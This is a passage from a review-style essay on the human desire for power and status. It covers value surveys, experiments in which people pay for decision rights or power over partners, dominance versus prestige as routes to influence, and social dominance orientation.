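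Schwartz and Bardi's explanation for the ranking gives a reason to expect this. They argue that societies need people to cooperate, to work productively and to satisfy some of their own desires, in that order of importance. Pursuing power often means harming or exploiting others, so parents and teachers discourage it, but allow enough of it to reward effort and justify the hierarchies that all societies have. A child brought up this way may stop wanting power, or may still want it but learn not to say so or not to notice. The survey would give the same result in each case.

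People's choices suggest a stronger wish for status than their value ratings do, and choices that require giving something up are harder to fake. The people in Huberman's experiment gave up money for only applause. In surveys by economists, people often say they would rather earn more than others, even if everyone, including themselves, would then have less money. These results are more about status than command, so they support the idea that people understate their wish to outrank others, but they do not show that people want to give orders.

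A national average reveals little about any one person. The standard deviation of about .4 in the national averages for power measures differences between countries, not between people in the same country. American students, for instance, rated power at 2.67 on average, slightly above the worldwide student average, and still ranked it last. In any of these countries a minority could rank power first, and a few such people may be enough to create competition for the leadership of a committee or party. The averages describe what most people say they value, so they cannot show that the wish for status is absent or equally weak in everyone.

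### Who chooses a lower rank?

Many people don't want a high rank when offered a choice, which is evidence against a universal wish for high status. In one study from *The Origins of Deference* (2012), by Cameron Anderson, Robb Willer, Gavin Kilduff and Courtney Brown, 88 per cent of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank in a laboratory task group. In another, which asked people about groups they already belonged to, such as workplaces, volunteer groups and sports teams, only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top.

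The authors explained the rest by how much people thought they could contribute to the group. Those who thought they contributed less preferred a lower rank, mainly because they thought the others expected them to take one. The 2015 review goes further and holds that these people chose a lower rank because they felt obliged to, not because they really preferred it.

That explanation probably fits some people better than others. A new member of a mountain rescue team who would rather not lead the next search may secretly want to lead but fear that the others would think her presumptuous. Or she may know that she would lead badly and that somebody could die. In that case she is responding to the demands of the job, and she would refuse it even if the others urged her to accept. Other researchers have found that some people would rather be the assistant in an art gallery than its owner, who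 has more power and status but also has to pay the rent.

The 2012 study concluded that nearly everyone may want respect, but that people differ widely in how much they want high rank. *Is Deference the Price of Being Reasonable?* (2017) starts from the same finding, that low-ranking members of a group value its respect as much as anyone else. Its four studies tested whether these members accept their rank partly because the group thinks well of those who defer. If so, people can give up rank to earn respect.

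Anderson and colleagues raise the possibility that people with almost no chance of high status come to want it less, to protect themselves. If they are right, people's survey answers about what they want would partly reflect which goals they have given up on.

### Societies that hold down would-be leaders

In some societies, the group stops individuals from gaining power over others. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed published accounts of 48 small-scale societies, many of them hunter-gatherer bands with no chief who could give orders. He argued that the members create this equality partly on purpose. When someone grows bossy, the others criticise or ridicule him, ignore his instructions, move away or, in extreme cases, kill him. Scholars had often attributed the equality to circumstances, since people who move camp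 frequently cannot store much wealth and can walk away from a leader they dislike.

The anthropologist Richard Lee found that when a !Kung hunter in the Kalahari brought in a large animal, others insulted the meat, and a well-mannered hunter played it down too. The !Kung told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief. This custom restrains claims to status as well as power, which counts against the idea that people everywhere approve of seeking admiration. But it does not abolish status, since the others still know who the good hunters are, and research that Anderson and colleagues cite finds that people in small-scale societies earn respect through skills such as hunting and medicine.

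Boehm concluded that humans have an inherited tendency to seek dominance, and that egalitarian societies restrain it without removing it. These societies ridicule, desert or execute people who try to take control, which they would hardly need to do if nobody ever tried. But this doesn't show that everyone has the tendency, because a few aggressive men in each generation could be enough to keep these customs alive. Boehm also relied on reports that ethnographers wrote for other purposes, which are more likely to mention a memorable bully than the many people who never wanted to be in charge.

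The customs do show that most members strongly dislike being under someone else's control and will act together to prevent it. That fits the high place of self-direction in Schwartz and Bardi's rankings better than the low place of power. So equality in these bands depends on power. When a band drives out a bully, its members control what happens to him by force or threat, even if none of them wants to give orders to the others.

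## Do people want power for itself or for what it brings?

Most people who seek power probably have some practical use for it. Members of a band who drive out a bully, for example, use power to stay free of his orders. A new head teacher gets a higher salary, her own room and fewer people telling her what to do, as well as authority over her staff. To find out whether she would want that authority for its own sake, a researcher would have to remove the job's other benefits. Economists do this by offering people control that cannot raise their own earnings and recording how much money they give up for it. Anyone who wants power only for its benefits should pay nothing.

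### Keeping a decision for oneself

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired players and gave one of them, the principal, the right to choose a project and the effort that went into it. These choices affected both players' earnings. The principal could keep this right or hand it to the other player, the agent. She first stated the least effort from the agent for which she would hand it over. At that level, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

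Keeping control and giving it up were each a gamble with known odds and prizes, so the experimenters later asked the principal to price both as ordinary lotteries, with no decision attached. A principal who cared only about money would price them equally. If she put a higher price on the gamble that came with giving up control, she must have required extra money to give it up. A large majority of participants priced the gambles this way, which means they valued the right to decide beyond its benefits.

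Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not show why people valued deciding. A principal might enjoy affecting the agent's earnings or dislike having the agent affect hers. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, found that people who valued deciding more also had a stronger preference for self-determination. When they stood to lose money, they also cared more about keeping others from interfering.

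In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) tested whether people prefer to choose for themselves when doing so brings no material advantage. A majority did, but a substantial minority preferred not to choose. In Freundt and Herz's *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, the preference for choosing was widespread in nine countries, but its strength differed greatly between them.

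### Deciding for somebody else

In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) tested whether people would pay for power over someone else when their own independence was not at stake. They recruited 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University. In each round, a player and an anonymous partner both stood to receive $12.30. The player could pay a fee, which varied between rounds up to $2, to set the partner's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The partner made no decisions, and so could not reward or punish the player. About 64 per cent of players paid a fee at least once, and 8 per cent paid at every price.

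Some players may have paid out of kindness or spite. To check, the researchers later offered each player the same results as a choice between two fixed outcomes. For example, a player who had paid $1 to give her partner $15, leaving herself $11.30, now chose between that outcome and $12.30 for each of them. If she had paid to help her partner, she should have chosen the first outcome again. But in 55 per cent of the cases in which players had paid a fee, they now took the equal split and kept their money. In those cases, they had apparently paid to make the choice themselves and cared little about the outcome.

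Pikulina and Tergiman grouped the 178 players whose choices were consistent by their preferences. About 48 per cent would not pay for power or for a particular result, 27.5 per cent paid for power alone, 4.5 per cent paid for both power and the result, and 11 per cent cared only about the result. Some 4 per cent disliked power, and 5 per cent fitted no category. The paper reports that 36 per cent had preferences for power, but that figure includes the people who disliked it. The share who liked it was 32 per cent.

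Players who paid for power alone would give up $1.08 on average, and more than half would give up at least $1.25, about a tenth of their money. They left their partners with $9.91 on average, less than the partners would have received if nobody had interfered, while players who cared about the result gave $16.04.

Almost nobody paid for power when the partner was a charity, or when paying only meant that a computer would pick the partner's earnings at random. Players seem to have wanted to make the decision themselves, and to make it for another person. They also paid less when they could lower a partner's earnings but not raise them above $12.30.

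In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let players at the University of Arizona buy power over a partner's earnings. The more they spent, up to $2, the further they could raise or lower those earnings, at a rate that changed from round to round. Of the players, 28 per cent raised their partners' earnings and never lowered them, 10 per cent lowered them and never raised them, 37 per cent did both, and 24 per cent bought power at most once. Many players bought a wider range than they used, for example by paying for the ability to add or remove $4 and then adding $1. Players did not buy more when they knew that the partner would see what they had done, so they do not seem to have been paying for recognition.

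Many of Gidseg's players spent as much to change a partner's points, which were worth nothing, as to change the partner's money. She takes this as evidence that people value control itself. But the players may also have changed the numbers because they were bored. Boredom may explain part of Gidseg's results, but it is a poor explanation for Pikulina and Tergiman's, because the version with the charity was presumably just as dull and players hardly paid for power in it.

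Both experiments took place at American universities. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, recruited 1,800 people online in Britain, Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal and the United States. They first looked for two ways of dividing money between two strangers that a participant liked equally, such as 2,000 points each, or 3,000 for one stranger and 1,600 for the other. They then asked participants how many of their own 2,000 points they would give up to choose between the two divisions themselves instead of leaving the choice to somebody else. Because participants liked both divisions equally, any points they gave up were for making the choice itself.

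The researchers found a suitable pair of divisions for 1,514 people. Of these, 41 per cent paid to keep the choice, 40 per cent would pay nothing, and 19 per cent paid to avoid choosing. People gave up 2.5 per cent of their points on average, but those who wanted the choice gave up 8.2 per cent and those who wanted to avoid it gave up 4.7 per cent. The sums were tiny because 1,200 points were worth only a pound, so the average payment was about 14 pence among those who wanted to choose and 8 pence among those who wanted to avoid it.

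The 19 per cent figure is surprising because 272 of Pikulina and Tergiman's 288 players accepted 25 cents to set a partner's earnings. But the choices in the two experiments differed. A player in Pennsylvania who did not want to harm anyone could take the 25 cents and still give her partner $12.30. In the later experiment, participants often had to choose between equal shares and a division that favoured one stranger over the other, and some people may not want to be responsible for that.

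### Influence or independence?

A head teacher may like her job mainly because fewer people can interfere with her. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) argue in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* that people usually want power for this reason. People can experience power as influence over others or as freedom from their influence. In nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, experiencing power as freedom predicted wanting more of it, but experiencing it as influence did not. Gaining freedom, but not influence, also reduced people's desire for power.

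Suppose a nurse applies to run her ward because she is tired of other people deciding when she works. Lammers and colleagues would expect her to lose interest in the post if the hospital let her set her own shifts. Inesi, Botti and colleagues (2011) similarly argue in *Power and Choice* that power and choice both satisfy a need for personal control and can replace each other. In their research, people who lacked power wanted more choice, and those with plenty of choice strove less for power.

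This seems to contradict the experiments in which people paid for influence over a partner. Players in the Power Game already knew their own earnings, so power could not make them freer, but about a third still wanted it. However, the two kinds of study test different things. Players in the games could buy influence alone for a dollar or so, whereas real positions also bring independence, which more people may care about. Lammers and colleagues also looked for general tendencies, and an average could easily hide a minority who love influence.

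Lammers and colleagues' evidence has two weaknesses. They found that typical positions of power make people feel both freer and more influential, so it is hard to tell which feeling people want. People may also be unable to report that they like influence, since their self-reported desire for power is almost unrelated to the need for power scored from stories they make up. Independence is probably the more common reason for wanting power, but influence attracts a sizeable minority even when it brings nothing else.

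### How much would be enough?

If people want power mainly to be independent, many of them should reach a point where they have enough. There is no good survey of how much power would satisfy people, but there is one about money, which is a form of power. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money it would take, ignoring the practical difficulty of getting it.

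The choices ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make someone the richest person in the world at the time. *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the researchers' own account for the British research centre CUSP, reports that fewer than 25 per cent chose $100 billion and that most people thought $10 million or less would do. Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire* adds that most people were content with $10 million or less in 86 per cent of the countries, and that in some countries the ideal was as low as $1 million.

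The money was hypothetical, so the answers need careful interpretation. They do suggest that some people have limited wants, because people gave up nothing by asking for more, and nearly everybody should have chosen the largest sum if everybody had unlimited wants. But people may have given modest answers to avoid looking greedy, and few can picture the difference between living on $10 million and $1 billion.

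Economists also objected that wants grow as people get richer. They cited research by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, based on American surveys between 1975 and 1991, as evidence that people replace satisfied wants with new ones. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reply that this conclusion rested on highly selective parts of the data, and they reanalysed the full set of 11,865 people. Even if they are right about those data, a schoolteacher who says that $10 million would be enough may be wrong, because she is predicting how she would feel if she were much richer.

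Her limit is also far above what she has. Most people will never own anything close to $10 million, so someone with limited wants could still spend her whole life trying to get richer. She would act differently from someone with unlimited wants only if she got the money. On the other hand, $10 million would free almost anyone from needing an employer, which fits the idea that people want independence more than control over others.

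Psychologists who study greed as a personality trait define it as always wanting more and never being satisfied with what one has. Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues published a seven-item questionnaire for it in 2015. People with higher scores kept more money for themselves when dividing a sum with somebody else, took more from a shared pool, and were less satisfied with their lives. This supports the view that some people are harder to satisfy than others, with evidence from behaviour as well as self-report. But scores run from low to high without a natural break, so they cannot show what share of people would never have enough.

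The best available estimate is therefore that somewhat under a quarter of people want as much money as they can get, while about three-quarters say they would stop at some amount. The second figure is a fair measure of what people say, but only weak evidence of what they would do if they had $10 million. It also counts anyone who asked for $1 billion, so wanting a limited amount does not always mean wanting a modest one.

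The figures for power over other people are even less certain. In the two experiments that best separated such power from its benefits, between about a third and two-fifths of people paid something for it. Only 4 per cent of Pikulina and Tergiman's consistent players paid the full $2 for power alone, but that was the highest price on offer, and some of those who paid it might have paid more. None of these experiments can show whether people who like influence ever reach a point where they want no more. To find out, researchers would have to keep offering the same people control over more partners and larger sums, and see who stopped paying for it.

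## Why do some people seek rank by intimidation and others by earning respect?

When a player in Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment paid to set a stranger's earnings, the experimenter enforced her decision, so she didn't have to frighten anybody or win them over. Elsewhere, people who want influence have to get others to go along with them. Dominance and prestige are two ways to do this, and most people use some of each. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, give the example of schoolteachers. Some pupils obey a teacher because she hands out punishments, and others follow her because they respect what she knows. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe dominance and prestige as strategies that anyone can use, rather than as two types of person.

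### Why defer to someone who can't hurt you?

People submit to threats to avoid harm. An animal that backs down from a stronger rival loses some food but avoids an injury, and even crayfish form stable orders of who gives way to whom. Human threats are usually less physical. For example, a restaurant owner who loses his temper unpredictably and might cut anyone's shifts will get a lot of obedience from waiters who need the money.

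Freely given deference is more puzzling, because the person who defers gives something up voluntarily. *The evolution of prestige*, by Henrich and Gil-White, explains it through learning. People get much of what they know by copying others, which takes less effort than working everything out for themselves, but only if they copy someone who does it well. Natural selection therefore favoured learners who could pick out the most successful people and copy them. But learning a difficult skill means spending a lot of time near an expert, who has no particular reason to put up with the learner, so she offers him deference in exchange for his company. An apprentice boatbuilder carries the master's tools, praises his work and lets him win arguments, and in return she gets to see how he bends a plank. Because learners compete for the best teachers, the most skilled people receive the most deference.

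People should therefore defer differently to prestige and to dominance. They should seek out someone with prestige, watch him closely and let his opinions change theirs. They should keep their distance from someone dominant, avoid meeting his eye, and do what he wants without coming to agree with him. The difference is not always visible, since a learner who thinks an expert is wrong may still go along with him to stay in his favour. Prestige also depends on what a group values. Cheng and colleagues point out that a clever professor probably has little influence over an amateur football team compared with its best player.

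Prestige can produce very unequal influence without threats. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, a recent study, combines a computer model with an experiment. In the model, groups ranged from egalitarian to autocratic depending on how strongly their members followed prestigious people. In the experiment, real people's tendency to do this was strong enough for a few individuals to lead decisions in the model. The researchers take this as a challenge to the idea that prehistoric societies were egalitarian. But the unequal groups existed only in the model, and people can have unequal influence without being able to give orders. A !Kung band, for example, could regularly follow its best tracker's advice and still ridicule him if he tried to command them.

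### Strangers on the moon

Cheng and colleagues tested whether intimidation and earning respect both work within the same group. They divided 191 Canadian students into 36 groups of four to six strangers, all men or all women. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a single ranking, and each member would earn $5 if that ranking scored well.

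Afterwards the students rated one another from 1 to 7 on statements that measured dominance, such as "I am afraid of him/her", and prestige, such as "I respect and admire him/her". They also rated how much each person had led the task, held high status and received attention. To measure influence without relying on opinions, the researchers compared each student's private ranking with the group's final one and took a smaller difference to mean more influence. Two assistants who didn't know the hypotheses also watched videos of the groups and rated every student.

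Group members saw both dominant students (r = .68) and prestigious students (r = .57) as influential. Dominance and prestige were unrelated to each other (r = .01). Dominance was positively correlated with perceived influence in 35 of the 36 groups, and prestige in 31. Group members liked prestigious students (r = .73) but were indifferent to dominant ones (r = −.06), so dominant students didn't need to be popular to have influence. Outside observers mildly disliked the dominant students.

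The links with actual decisions were much weaker. Dominance and prestige each correlated only .17 with how close the group's ranking came to a student's own. About 55 of 100 students in the upper half on dominance would also be in the upper half on this measure of influence, compared with 50 by chance. The measure is also imperfect, because a student who said nothing would score as influential if their private answers happened to match what most people thought.

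The dominant students also probably did not frighten anyone. The average dominance rating was 2.34 out of 7, and a student who disliked a bossy stranger could go home after 20 minutes. In a second study, 59 other students watched clips of the groups while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They looked more at people they rated high in dominance or prestige, even after the researchers controlled for talking time and seating position. But dominance ratings correlated .68 with talking time, which suggests that viewers partly mistook talkativeness for dominance. People can also mistake boldness for dominance. In *Risk-taking influences perceived dominance, prestige, and leadership endorsement in Japanese adults* (2025), participants gave risk-takers an average dominance score of 4.70 and people who avoided risks 2.84, although taking a risk threatens nobody. Cheng and colleagues' results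 are therefore good evidence that pushy people gain influence among strangers, but weaker evidence that they do so through fear.

### Who wants to be feared, and who wants to be admired?

People who use the two strategies tend to differ in personality. Cheng and colleagues summarise earlier studies, including Cheng, Tracy and Henrich's *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status* (2010), which used self-ratings and peer ratings. People who relied on dominance tended to be aggressive and narcissistic, while those who relied on prestige tended to be agreeable, conscientious and well accepted, with high self-esteem. Those who relied on prestige also had skills that their own group valued, such as sporting ability and giving good advice among university athletes, and hunting and producing food among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon.

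These findings describe people who have prestige, who may differ from those who want it. In *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019) point out that the 2010 questionnaire mixes having with wanting. Its dominance items are about wishes and pleasures ("I enjoy having control over others"), but its prestige items are about what a person already has ("Members of my group respect and admire me").

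Suessenbach and colleagues wrote a questionnaire that measures only motives. It separates dominance, the wish to make others do one's will; prestige, the wish for admiration and respect; and leadership, the wish to take responsibility for a group and direct it towards a common goal. Their examples of people with each kind of power were Stalin, Stephen Hawking and Angela Merkel, respectively. From 57 statements and goals, they kept ten for each motive, with shorter versions of six and four. A model with three separate motives fitted the answers of 400 people much better than models with one or two. Still, the three motives correlated between .39 and .53, so people who want one kind of power tend to want the others.

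Scores for the questionnaire's leadership motive correlated .89 with the dominance scale of the Personality Research Form, one of the oldest and most widely used questionnaires in the field, and .85 with a newer power scale. This is a problem with both earlier scales, because people who score high on them may mainly want to lead.

The three motives went with different traits in the same 400 people:

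| Correlation with | Dominance motive | Prestige motive | Leadership motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .23 | .29 | .52 |
| Narcissistic admiration (wanting to seem special and impressive) | .55 | .58 | .56 |
| Narcissistic rivalry (running other people down) | .64 | .31 | .16 |
| Preference for inequality between groups | .34 | .05 | .15 |
| Helping others, by their own account | .04 | .19 | .32 |
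| Number of leading positions in the last five years | .19 | .23 | .42 |

People with a strong dominance motive were also angrier, more verbally aggressive and less agreeable, and men scored higher on this motive than women by a little over half a standard deviation. This fits the earlier picture of dominant people, but the prestige results fit less well. People who wanted admiration were no more agreeable than others, were as likely to think themselves special as those who wanted dominance, and were unusually afraid of losing their reputation. So even if admired people are often warm and secure, those who long for admiration may be neither.

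These answers were all self-reported, and people who want admiration have a reason to present themselves well. In a further study of 939 people, those with a stronger prestige motive scored higher on every kind of moral concern, which Suessenbach and colleagues had predicted partly because appearing moral wins respect. They therefore also looked at behaviour. In one experiment, people decided how to split £3 with a stranger who had to accept whatever they offered, and some had first received nothing from other supposed players. Only the dominance motive predicted hostile or retaliatory choices. In another study, only the leadership motive predicted holding a higher position at work. Perhaps people who want to lead get promoted, or people who get promoted learn to like leading.

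Some people may want dominance for protection. Stavrova (2023), in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, found that people with a low opinion of human nature scored higher on the dominance motive but not on the other two motives. They wanted power more to avoid being exploited than to exploit others. Lammers and colleagues similarly found that most people who desire power want it for independence, but a cynic may think that controlling others is the only way to stay free of them.

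Circumstances also affect whether people use intimidation. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich point out in *Dominance in humans* that institutional authority tends to bring out dominance because it lets a person reward and punish others. In *When all is unequal, the rich get dominant* (2025), people reported behaving more dominantly if they had higher social standing or saw more inequality around them. But forceful people may climb higher, so the study can't show that money or position made them forceful. Cheng and colleagues suggest another reason for intimidation, citing research by Fast and Chen in which powerful people became aggressive when they felt incompetent. Someone who doubts that he can earn respect has less to lose by intimidating others.

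### Leaders with something to lose

A capable subordinate helps a team but may also be the person most likely to replace its leader. In five experiments, Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, studied how leaders handle this conflict. In most cases the leaders acted in the group's interest. But when the hierarchy was unstable and leaders could lose their positions, those high in dominance motivation put their own power first. They withheld valuable information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, and kept a capable one from influencing the task. Leaders low in dominance motivation did not do this, even when their positions were just as insecure.

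The selfish behaviour disappeared when the group was competing against a rival group. A leader whose team is about to lose a contract to another firm needs her best people, so sidelining them could harm her more than keeping them. A common enemy may also make leaders see the group's success as their own. Other research that Suessenbach and colleagues cite suggests that groups prefer dominant leaders in wars and crises and more cooperative ones in peacetime. If so, groups most want dominant leaders when those leaders are least likely to undermine them.

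Suessenbach and colleagues observe that Maner and Mead's scale for dominance motivation contains statements such as "I would make a good leader", and so seems closer to their own leadership motive. If so, the finding would be more troubling, because people who simply want to lead would hold back a talented colleague when they feel threatened. In Suessenbach and colleagues' surveys, people who wanted to lead also reported helping others more than most. The same manager could mentor her staff generously for years, then stop when one of them starts to look like her successor.

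### How long does intimidation work?

Cheng and colleagues' groups broke up after 20 minutes, too soon for members to resent a bully or act against him. Intimidation seems to work less well as people grow up. In research that Cheng and colleagues review, children aged three to six who snatched, insulted or hit were as likely to control a toy as those who made suggestions and offered help. At nine to thirteen, threats and physical strength were still the best predictors of influence, but at fourteen to seventeen they no longer predicted it. Forceful behaviour still has some effect in adulthood, however. It did in Cheng and colleagues' own groups, and in an earlier study of university sports teams, members saw both dominant and prestigious teammates as leaders.

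According to *The Leader Ship was destined to sink*, people think well of narcissistic leaders at first but not later. Dominance and prestige can each help a narcissist become a leader. His standing probably declines later because he goes on being dominant and never earns much prestige, but colleagues might also tire of his other habits, such as talking about himself.

Followers can also band together to resist and even topple a dominant leader, as Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues report in three studies with 1,246 people. Boehm described the same behaviour in hunter-gatherer bands. This suggests that intimidation works best where followers can't easily combine, as when a landlord's tenants have never met.

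Stavrova's research shows that many people who want dominance never reach the top. In virtual teams, cynical people were less likely to emerge as leaders. Among about 9,000 employees whom she followed for up to ten years, the more cynical ones were less likely to reach a leadership position. Cynicism itself may hold people back, since few managers want to promote someone who trusts nobody. Still, the study shows that people can want dominance for a long time without getting it.

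### Does fear earn status at all?

Some researchers deny that dominance is a separate route to status. In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) compared theories of whether status depends on a person's ability and willingness to benefit others, to harm them, or both. Competence-based theories predict that only benefits count, conflict-based theories give most weight to harm, and the two-route theory includes both. Using judgements from 14 nations about how various characteristics affect status, Durkee and colleagues concluded that people give status for benefits and that the capacity to harm adds little. A related study by the same research group, described in UT Austin's *Social Status Helped and Hindered by the Same Behaviors and Traits Worldwide*, surveyed 2,751 people in 14 nations and found that intelligence and honesty raised status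 in all of them.

The primatologist Bernard Chapais has made a different objection, that dominance is itself a kind of competence. A man who fights well can protect his friends, so they may defer to him because he is useful, not because he scares them.

Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2021), in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, replied to Durkee and colleagues by examining how closely their predictors were related. Many traits make a person both useful and dangerous. If almost everyone who can hurt you can also protect you, it is hard to tell from a statistical analysis which ability people are responding to, and the analysis may attribute the whole effect to one. Zeng and colleagues accept that dominance and prestige often go together, since strength or aggression can benefit others, and people may mistake signs of dominance for signs of skill. According to *The interpersonal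 and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a recent review, every study that measured both and accounted for this overlap has found them to be distinct.

People may also be wrong about what raises status, which is a problem for studies that ask them. Cheng and colleagues had already warned of this in 2013, citing a study of married couples who thought an accommodating way of talking would win them influence, but those who talked that way had less say in decisions.

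Much of the disagreement is about what "status" means. If it means respect, Durkee and colleagues are very likely right, because hardly anyone respects a man just for being frightening. Cheng and colleagues use it to mean the deference, influence and access to resources that a person receives for any reason, and a feared restaurant owner receives some of each. Researchers still don't know how often dominance brings these benefits outside the laboratory, because the groups they can study most easily are those whose members are free to leave.

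Some researchers now divide respect into status earned by competence and status earned by virtue. Henrich and Gil-White's theory of learning explains status earned by virtue less directly. In *People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status* (2025), people were less willing to deceive someone for their own gain if that person had risen through virtue than through dominance or competence. Colleagues may therefore admire a brilliant surgeon but be less honest with her than with a modest nurse known for her kindness.

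## Why do some people favour hierarchy between groups?

People can gain rank for themselves by frightening or impressing others, but some people care more about the rank of whole groups. For example, a retired postal clerk might never have wanted to supervise anybody, yet firmly believe that his country should dominate its neighbours. Margaret, the school librarian, is a milder case. She scored high on social dominance orientation (SDO), the preference for hierarchy between groups.

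SDO comes from social dominance theory, which tries to explain why such hierarchies last. According to *Framing Social Dominance* (Aiello, Pratto and Pierro, 2013), the theory attributes their persistence mainly to discrimination by institutions and to ideologies that people learn from their culture. Pratto and colleagues call these ideologies "legitimizing myths", explanations that a whole society takes for granted, whether or not they are true. One example is the belief that poor people are poor because they are lazy. Other ideologies, such as the belief that all humans are God's children, weaken hierarchy. People in the same society hear much the same ideologies, and Pratto and colleagues introduced SDO to explain why they accept different ones.

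### Domination and inequality

The current questionnaire, SDO7, has 16 statements. Eight measure support for some groups actively dominating others. *Social dominance orientation underlies social valuation in a competitive social hierarchy* lists all eight, including "Some groups of people must be kept in their place" and "Group dominance is a poor principle", which is scored in reverse. The other eight measure opposition to equality. The published *SDO7 Scale* includes "Group equality should not be our primary goal" and, scored in reverse, "Group equality should be our ideal".

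Someone can score high on one half of the scale and low on the other. A businessman may be horrified by the persecution of immigrants and still oppose every policy meant to raise their incomes. The equality half can also be interpreted in more than one way. A person who puts liberty first could agree that equality should not be the primary goal without wanting any group at the bottom.

Ho, Sidanius and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature of Social Dominance Orientation*, tested whether the two halves predict different attitudes in six American samples, after allowing for the overlap between the halves. In predicting support for war, torture, the persecution of immigrants and openly racist beliefs, the domination half did better in 28 of 40 comparisons, equally well in 11 and worse in one. In predicting political conservatism and opposition to welfare, affirmative action and the redistribution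 of wealth, the equality half did better in 24 of 37 comparisons, equally well in 12 and worse in one.

The older version of the scale could not have settled this, because all its statements about domination favoured hierarchy and all its statements about equality opposed it. A person who tends to agree with any statement would have seemed to support both. In the new version, each half has as many statements for hierarchy as against it, and people's answers still separate into the two parts. Total scores on the old and new versions correlated between .88 and .95, so findings from the older scale remain useful.

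### Is it just ambition?

Pratto and colleagues expected SDO to be unrelated to personal dominance. They gave their students two dominance questionnaires and concluded from the results that SDO was distinct from it.

In the survey by Suessenbach and colleagues, a preference for inequality between groups (SDO) correlated .34 with the wish to make others do one's will, and only .15 with the wish to lead, which is close to what one of those two questionnaires measures. People who think it natural for the strong to push the weak around may well think the same about groups. But most of the variation in SDO is unrelated to how much people want to be in charge.

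SDO scores are also fairly steady. When 25 students answered the questionnaire twice, three months apart, their scores correlated .81. Pratto and colleagues also retested 46 men, chosen for very high or very low scores, between six weeks and eight months later. The correlation was .84, and every man was still in his original high or low group. Testing only extreme scorers makes the correlation higher than it would be among ordinary people, and the student sample was small. Even so, SDO scores seem steadier than need-for-power scores based on stories.

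### Tough minds

Researchers have looked for the origins of social dominance orientation (SDO) mainly in personality, in people's beliefs about the world and in the position of their group, though some have also compared twins or studied cognitive ability.

Sibley and Duckitt pooled 71 studies with 22,068 participants and found that people low in agreeableness, who are less warm and cooperative, tended to score higher on SDO. This contradicts Pratto and colleagues' expectation that SDO would be independent of the five broad traits that most personality questionnaires measure, which include agreeableness. Low openness to experience, another of the five, was only weakly linked to higher SDO. SDO entirely accounted for the link between low agreeableness and prejudice, which suggests that disagreeable people are more prejudiced only to the extent that they also favour hierarchy.

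People may favour hierarchy more because they lack tenderness than because they are bad-tempered. *Personality and Prejudice*, a study of 454 undergraduates, used HEXACO, a newer six-trait model of personality that counts sentimentality towards others as part of emotionality instead of agreeableness. In this model, low emotionality predicted SDO but low agreeableness did not. Ho and colleagues found that people high on either half of SDO had less sympathy for others in trouble. The domination half was also more closely related than the equality half was to low honesty-humility, the sixth HEXACO trait, which concerns whether people will cheat or exploit others to get ahead.

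It is harder to show that personality comes first. In longitudinal analyses of a national sample, agreeableness and openness predicted later SDO and right-wing authoritarianism, with no sign of the reverse. But Ho and colleagues cite other research in which SDO predicted later personality. Spending years defending the view that weak groups deserve their place might make someone more callous.

### Two views of a dangerous or competitive world

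The psychologist John Duckitt proposed the dual-process model to explain how personality leads to a preference for hierarchy. In this model, people who are tough-minded, meaning hard and unsentimental, come to see life as a competitive jungle in which the strong win and the weak lose. This belief makes power and superiority seem worth having, so they favour a society in which some groups dominate others, and they score high on SDO. They then look down on groups that have little, or resent those that compete with their own.

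The other path in the model leads to right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), a preference for obedience, convention and punishing people who disobey or break convention. It starts with people who like to conform. They come to see the world as a dangerous place in which bad people threaten decent ones, so they value safety and order most and want strong authorities and traditional rules. They dislike groups that seem threatening or that reject the customs they rely on.

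A man high in social dominance orientation (SDO) and a woman high in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) could easily sign the same petition against a refugee hostel, he because he thinks the newcomers will compete for jobs and she because she worries about crime. The dual-process model predicts that they would disagree about other groups. Duckitt and Sibley (2007), in *Right Wing Authoritarianism, Social Dominance Orientation and The Dimensions of Generalized Prejudice*, asked 212 people to rate 24 groups that are often disliked. The ratings fell into three clusters: groups that people see as dangerous, groups that they look down on, and dissident groups. RWA was associated with dislike of the dangerous groups, SDO with dislike of the groups that people look down on, and both with dislike of the dissidents.

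Perry and colleagues (2013) pooled 46 studies of the model's two worldviews and found that a competitive worldview was more strongly linked to SDO than a dangerous worldview was to RWA. Later analysis suggests that much of this gap comes from overlap between the questions used to measure competitive worldview and SDO. Believing that life is a contest in which the fittest should come out on top is close to believing that some groups belong on top, so the two scales partly measure the same belief.

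Studies that follow people over time avoid some of this problem, because a question's wording doesn't change between sessions. In one with 165 participants, those who saw the world as more competitive later rose in SDO, and those who saw it as more dangerous rose in RWA. The researchers also found an unexpected effect of RWA in the reverse direction. In New Zealand, people of European descent who lived among more immigrants came to see the world as less dangerous and less competitive, and their RWA and SDO fell accordingly.

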